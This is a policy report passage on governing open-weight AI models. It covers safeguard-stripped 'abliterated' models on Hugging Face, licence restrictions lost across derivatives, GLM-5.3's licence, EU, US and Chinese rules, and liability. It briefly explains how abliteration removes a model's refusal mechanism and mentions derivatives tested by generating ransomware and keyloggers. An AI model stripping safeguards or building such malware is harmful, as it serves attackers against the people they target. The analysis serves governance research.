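Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, which don't fit on a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 377 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Running it therefore requires at least five 80-gigabyte processors, while the larger gpt-oss model needs one. Tse and colleagues think this means most of the risk from the largest open models comes from well-resourced actors. Most other people would have to rent processors or use a hosting service, and the company providing either could cut them off. So far these companies don't seem to monitor their customers closely, since none stopped Epoch AI's work on Firefox.

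### What Hugging Face removes

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer). Abliteration relies on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and other researchers that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much less likely to refuse.

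The number of abliterated models on the site has grown from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. These counts cover only models whose makers advertise the change. They may include several compressed versions of the same model, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the number of different altered models.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear how the policy applies to a model that has only had its refusals removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". A security professional may want such a model for the same legitimate reasons as the defenders who find hosted models too restrictive.

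Hugging Face has acted in at least one clear case. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". But in November the same user still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, along with an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. A different user offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers say they tested it by having it generate ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

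If a hosting site enforces its policy mainly by reading models' names and descriptions, uploaders can evade the policy by using blander wording. Testing what each model does would work better but cost far more. A reasonable compromise would be to test derivatives of the few most capable open models and review other models only when someone complains.

A takedown doesn't remove copies people have already saved, and there can soon be a lot of them. Hugging Face's counter showed 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 on September 2, five days after the release, according to *GLM-5.3*. Still, a takedown makes an altered model harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the altered model to everyone.

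Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models from every developer and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips. He also said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, which has more than 3 million models. Nvidia can afford to test more of them, but it is also the site's largest contributor of open models and sells the hardware they run on, so it has a commercial reason to keep the rules permissive.

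### What a licence can forbid

A developer that publishes weights attaches a licence, which sets the terms for using and sharing them. Common open-source licences allow almost any use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains why a developer can't easily add a ban on harmful uses to Apache 2.0, one of the most popular. That licence grants broad rights unconditionally, doesn't require users to accept it, and lists all the conditions for passing the work on.

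Developers who want to forbid certain uses therefore write their own licence or use a "responsible AI licence" (RAIL). RAILs prohibit uses such as surveillance and disinformation, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). In the model card study, 17.8% of models had a custom licence with rules on acceptable use. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy.

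A ban in a licence mostly influences people who worry about being sued, such as bankers, whose lawyers will read the licence before the bank uses the model. It has little effect on fraudsters, who won't read it. To enforce a ban, the developer has to discover the violation, identify the violator and win in a court that has power over them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's Llama models were put to Chinese military use even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

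### How restrictions disappear

Licence terms also tend to get lost when people modify a model and share the result. A fine-tuned model inherits the original's capabilities, but whoever uploads it has to restate the restrictions on its page. To measure how often the terms are lost, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected data on 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They found 1,916 that carried ethical restrictions and weren't based on another model, then followed 133,812 descendants of these models.

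Public evidence of the restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps, where a step is one modification such as fine-tuning or compression. The share of descendants that still showed restrictions after *n* steps was therefore roughly

2^(−n/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. A company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a compressed version of a restricted model will probably see no sign of the restriction.

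The researchers also ran a stricter test, checking whether an outsider could work out a model's position from public information about it and its ancestors. The evidence was good enough for 38% of models after one step, and for only 9% after seven. It fell short mainly because licences were missing. RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026) found that almost 70% of models on the site had no licence.

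Averaging several models can also weaken licence restrictions, though the effect was small. When all the source models with known licence terms were restricted, 4.5% of the merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 6.6% when the source models' terms conflicted.

Ordinary software has this problem to a lesser degree. Xu and colleagues compared the models with packages for the programming language Python, scoring licences from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strict). In chains that began with a strictly licensed package, the average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off. A software package normally includes a machine-readable list of the packages it depends on, but a model's weights contain no such list.

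Terms attached to training data also get lost. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed 87,639 fully documented chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 37.5% of them, at least one type of licence condition disappeared. These chains were better documented than most, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

These studies measure whether people can see a licence's restrictions, which matters because a company can't comply with terms it doesn't know about. But a restriction may legally bind someone who never saw it, or be unenforceable even if it is visible. The classifier that Xu and colleagues used also missed about 9% of restrictive licences in a test.

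Hugging Face could fix part of this. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which the site fills in a model's missing licence from its ancestors. When the rule covered less than half of the affected models, it didn't extend the seven-step limit at all, partly because many families have no ancestor with a clear licence. Requiring every model to have a declared licence, with a restrictive default if nothing is known, worked much better and extended the limit to about 20 steps on average at 75% coverage. Such a requirement would help honest companies a good deal but would hardly affect criminals.

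### GLM-5.3's condition for large companies

Some Chinese developers have recently added commercial conditions to their licences, while Google and Meta have moved to Apache 2.0. The table draws on Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026) and, for Llama 3.1, on *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*.

| Model | Condition |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None beyond the permissive MIT licence |
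| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's security review, for model services whose owners have revenue above $10 billion |
| Kimi K3 | A commercial agreement, for companies that sell access or fine-tuning |
| MiniMax M3 | A commercial agreement above a revenue threshold, plus prohibited uses |
| Llama 3.1 | Separate permission for very large platforms, plus naming rules |

GLM-5.3's licence copies the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition. If a company offers others access to models as a service, and it and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any 12 months, it must pass a review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers, within reason. Brand and Lambert note that the threshold is very high compared with similar licences, and that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", which adds uncertainty.

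The condition applies to companies like Amazon and Microsoft, which already have the staff and systems to detect abuse. A small hosting service that monitors nothing can use the model freely, and so can anyone who runs it privately. As a safety measure, the condition seems aimed at the wrong companies. Z.ai may have wanted bargaining power over the big cloud companies, or a way to make sure the services with the most users are secure. It also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence, and people downloaded it almost five times as often as the larger model.

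### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. The provider must give technical documentation to regulators and downstream companies, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. If the weights are public and the licence is free and open, the provider doesn't have to supply the documentation. A licence with special conditions for large companies, like GLM-5.3's, probably doesn't count as free and open.

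This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their providers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties, though it makes some harder to carry out.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release and encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

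Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24. The new provider is responsible only for the modification.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing than this limit, so a hospital that adapts a model to its notes doesn't take on the duties of OpenAI or Z.ai. Computing is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Removing a model's refusals takes even less computing than ordinary fine-tuning, yet it can matter more for safety than months of further training. Someone who uploads an abliterated GLM-5.3 therefore usually doesn't become its provider under the guidelines.

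Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. These powers give it influence over a company with European customers, but very little over an anonymous uploader.

### Laws and proposals in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills under consideration in Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

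- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.

Approval before release suits open-weight models well, because it is the last moment at which an order can prevent copies from spreading.

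A regulator that approves models must also decide when a modified copy counts as a new model. Requiring approval for every derivative would mean examining thousands of small changes a day. But if derivatives were exempt, a developer could get approval for a model with strong refusals, and someone else could upload a version without them the next day. The regulator could avoid much of this problem by testing the original model without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

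American rules are harder to apply to developers in China, who make most of the strongest open-weight models. On November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use these models, such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The report recommends building up an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing the extraction of American models' abilities, and agreeing lasting rules with allies (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

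The chairs compare the situation with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to find than equipment, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. A ban would therefore depend on the same records that Xu and colleagues found missing after a few steps. If a contractor hands over a model's weights, investigators could compare them with those of known models.

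Such a ban might reduce American companies' dependence on China, but it wouldn't do much about misuse. The report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American purchasing rule would not have affected the attacker.

### What China says about open models

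China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but they mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights, according to Özcan and colleagues. Newer guidance from TC260, a national standards body, deals with open models more directly. It recommends that developers and open-source communities work together more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security, according to Tse and colleagues. A developer that ignores these recommendations doesn't necessarily break the law.

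In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivralry* (2026). Requiring even a simple licence for a new open release would give the government a chance to delay it. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but it could also use the power to keep valuable technology in China. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreigners' access to its most advanced models.

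### Who pays for the harm

A person who uses a model to commit a crime is responsible for the crime, whoever trained or altered the model. It is much less clear who else a victim could sue, and the answer depends on the country and on whether payment was involved.

The EU has the clearest rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product and sells it counts as the manufacturer. If a firm sells a medical assistant fine-tuned from an open model, and it recommends a fatal dose, the victim's family could sue the firm even if the fault came from the original model.

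The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free is probably exempt. It is harder to say whether a company acts commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service. The directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury and damaged property, so a hacked bank couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

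*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes applying the same logic to commercial distributors of open-weight models, making them responsible for foreseeable harm in proportion to their role. This would give hosting sites and cloud companies a financial reason to check what they offer. It might also make them reject harmless models from unknown developers, because checking each model would cost more than they earned from it.

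In the United States, a victim would usually have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this led to the harm. A developer could argue that it isn't responsible because a stranger removed the safeguards and a criminal used the model to cause harm. The victim could answer that both were foreseeable, since OpenAI, for example, warned of this when it released gpt-oss. The question isn't settled. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to fit an agent that breaks into a system on its own better than a tool that does what a fraudster intends. If several people have modified a model, they could also dispute whose model it is.

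### Should governments restrict the most capable releases?

Özcan and colleagues want stricter release conditions for more capable models. They argue that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In an opinion piece for Transformer, they suggest that in future, only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights of some models. Schools and small businesses could still download less capable ones.

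Opponents doubt that such limits would work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that weights are less like uranium centrifuges than like encryption software, which spread across borders despite governments' attempts to control it. If governments close off access, people may get models from places that are harder to monitor. The paper instead favours controls on AI chips that no one could activate without the agreement of several countries. Because these controls could create a new concentration of power, it also proposes public logs, outside audits and an expiry date.

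Governments have a realistic chance of preventing the release of a model like GLM-5.3, because very few organisations can train one. The comparison with encryption is therefore only partly right, since a good programmer can write encryption software from a published description.

A more persuasive objection is that restriction lets a few companies and governments control everyone else's access, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026.

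The companies in this debate have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open weights, after reports that the Trump administration was considering them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic didn't sign. Masnick (2026), a critic of the proposed limits, accuses Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while supporting rules that would remove what makes open models useful.

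A restriction in one country could easily backfire. If the United States limited only its own developers, companies that wanted open weights would have even more reason to choose Chinese models, and the House committees want to reduce dependence on those models. A narrow limit that covered only models well ahead of anything people can already download would affect most users little, because they could keep using the models they have. But it would have to include China, and the two governments would have to agree on how to measure "well ahead" before the next model made the question irrelevant.
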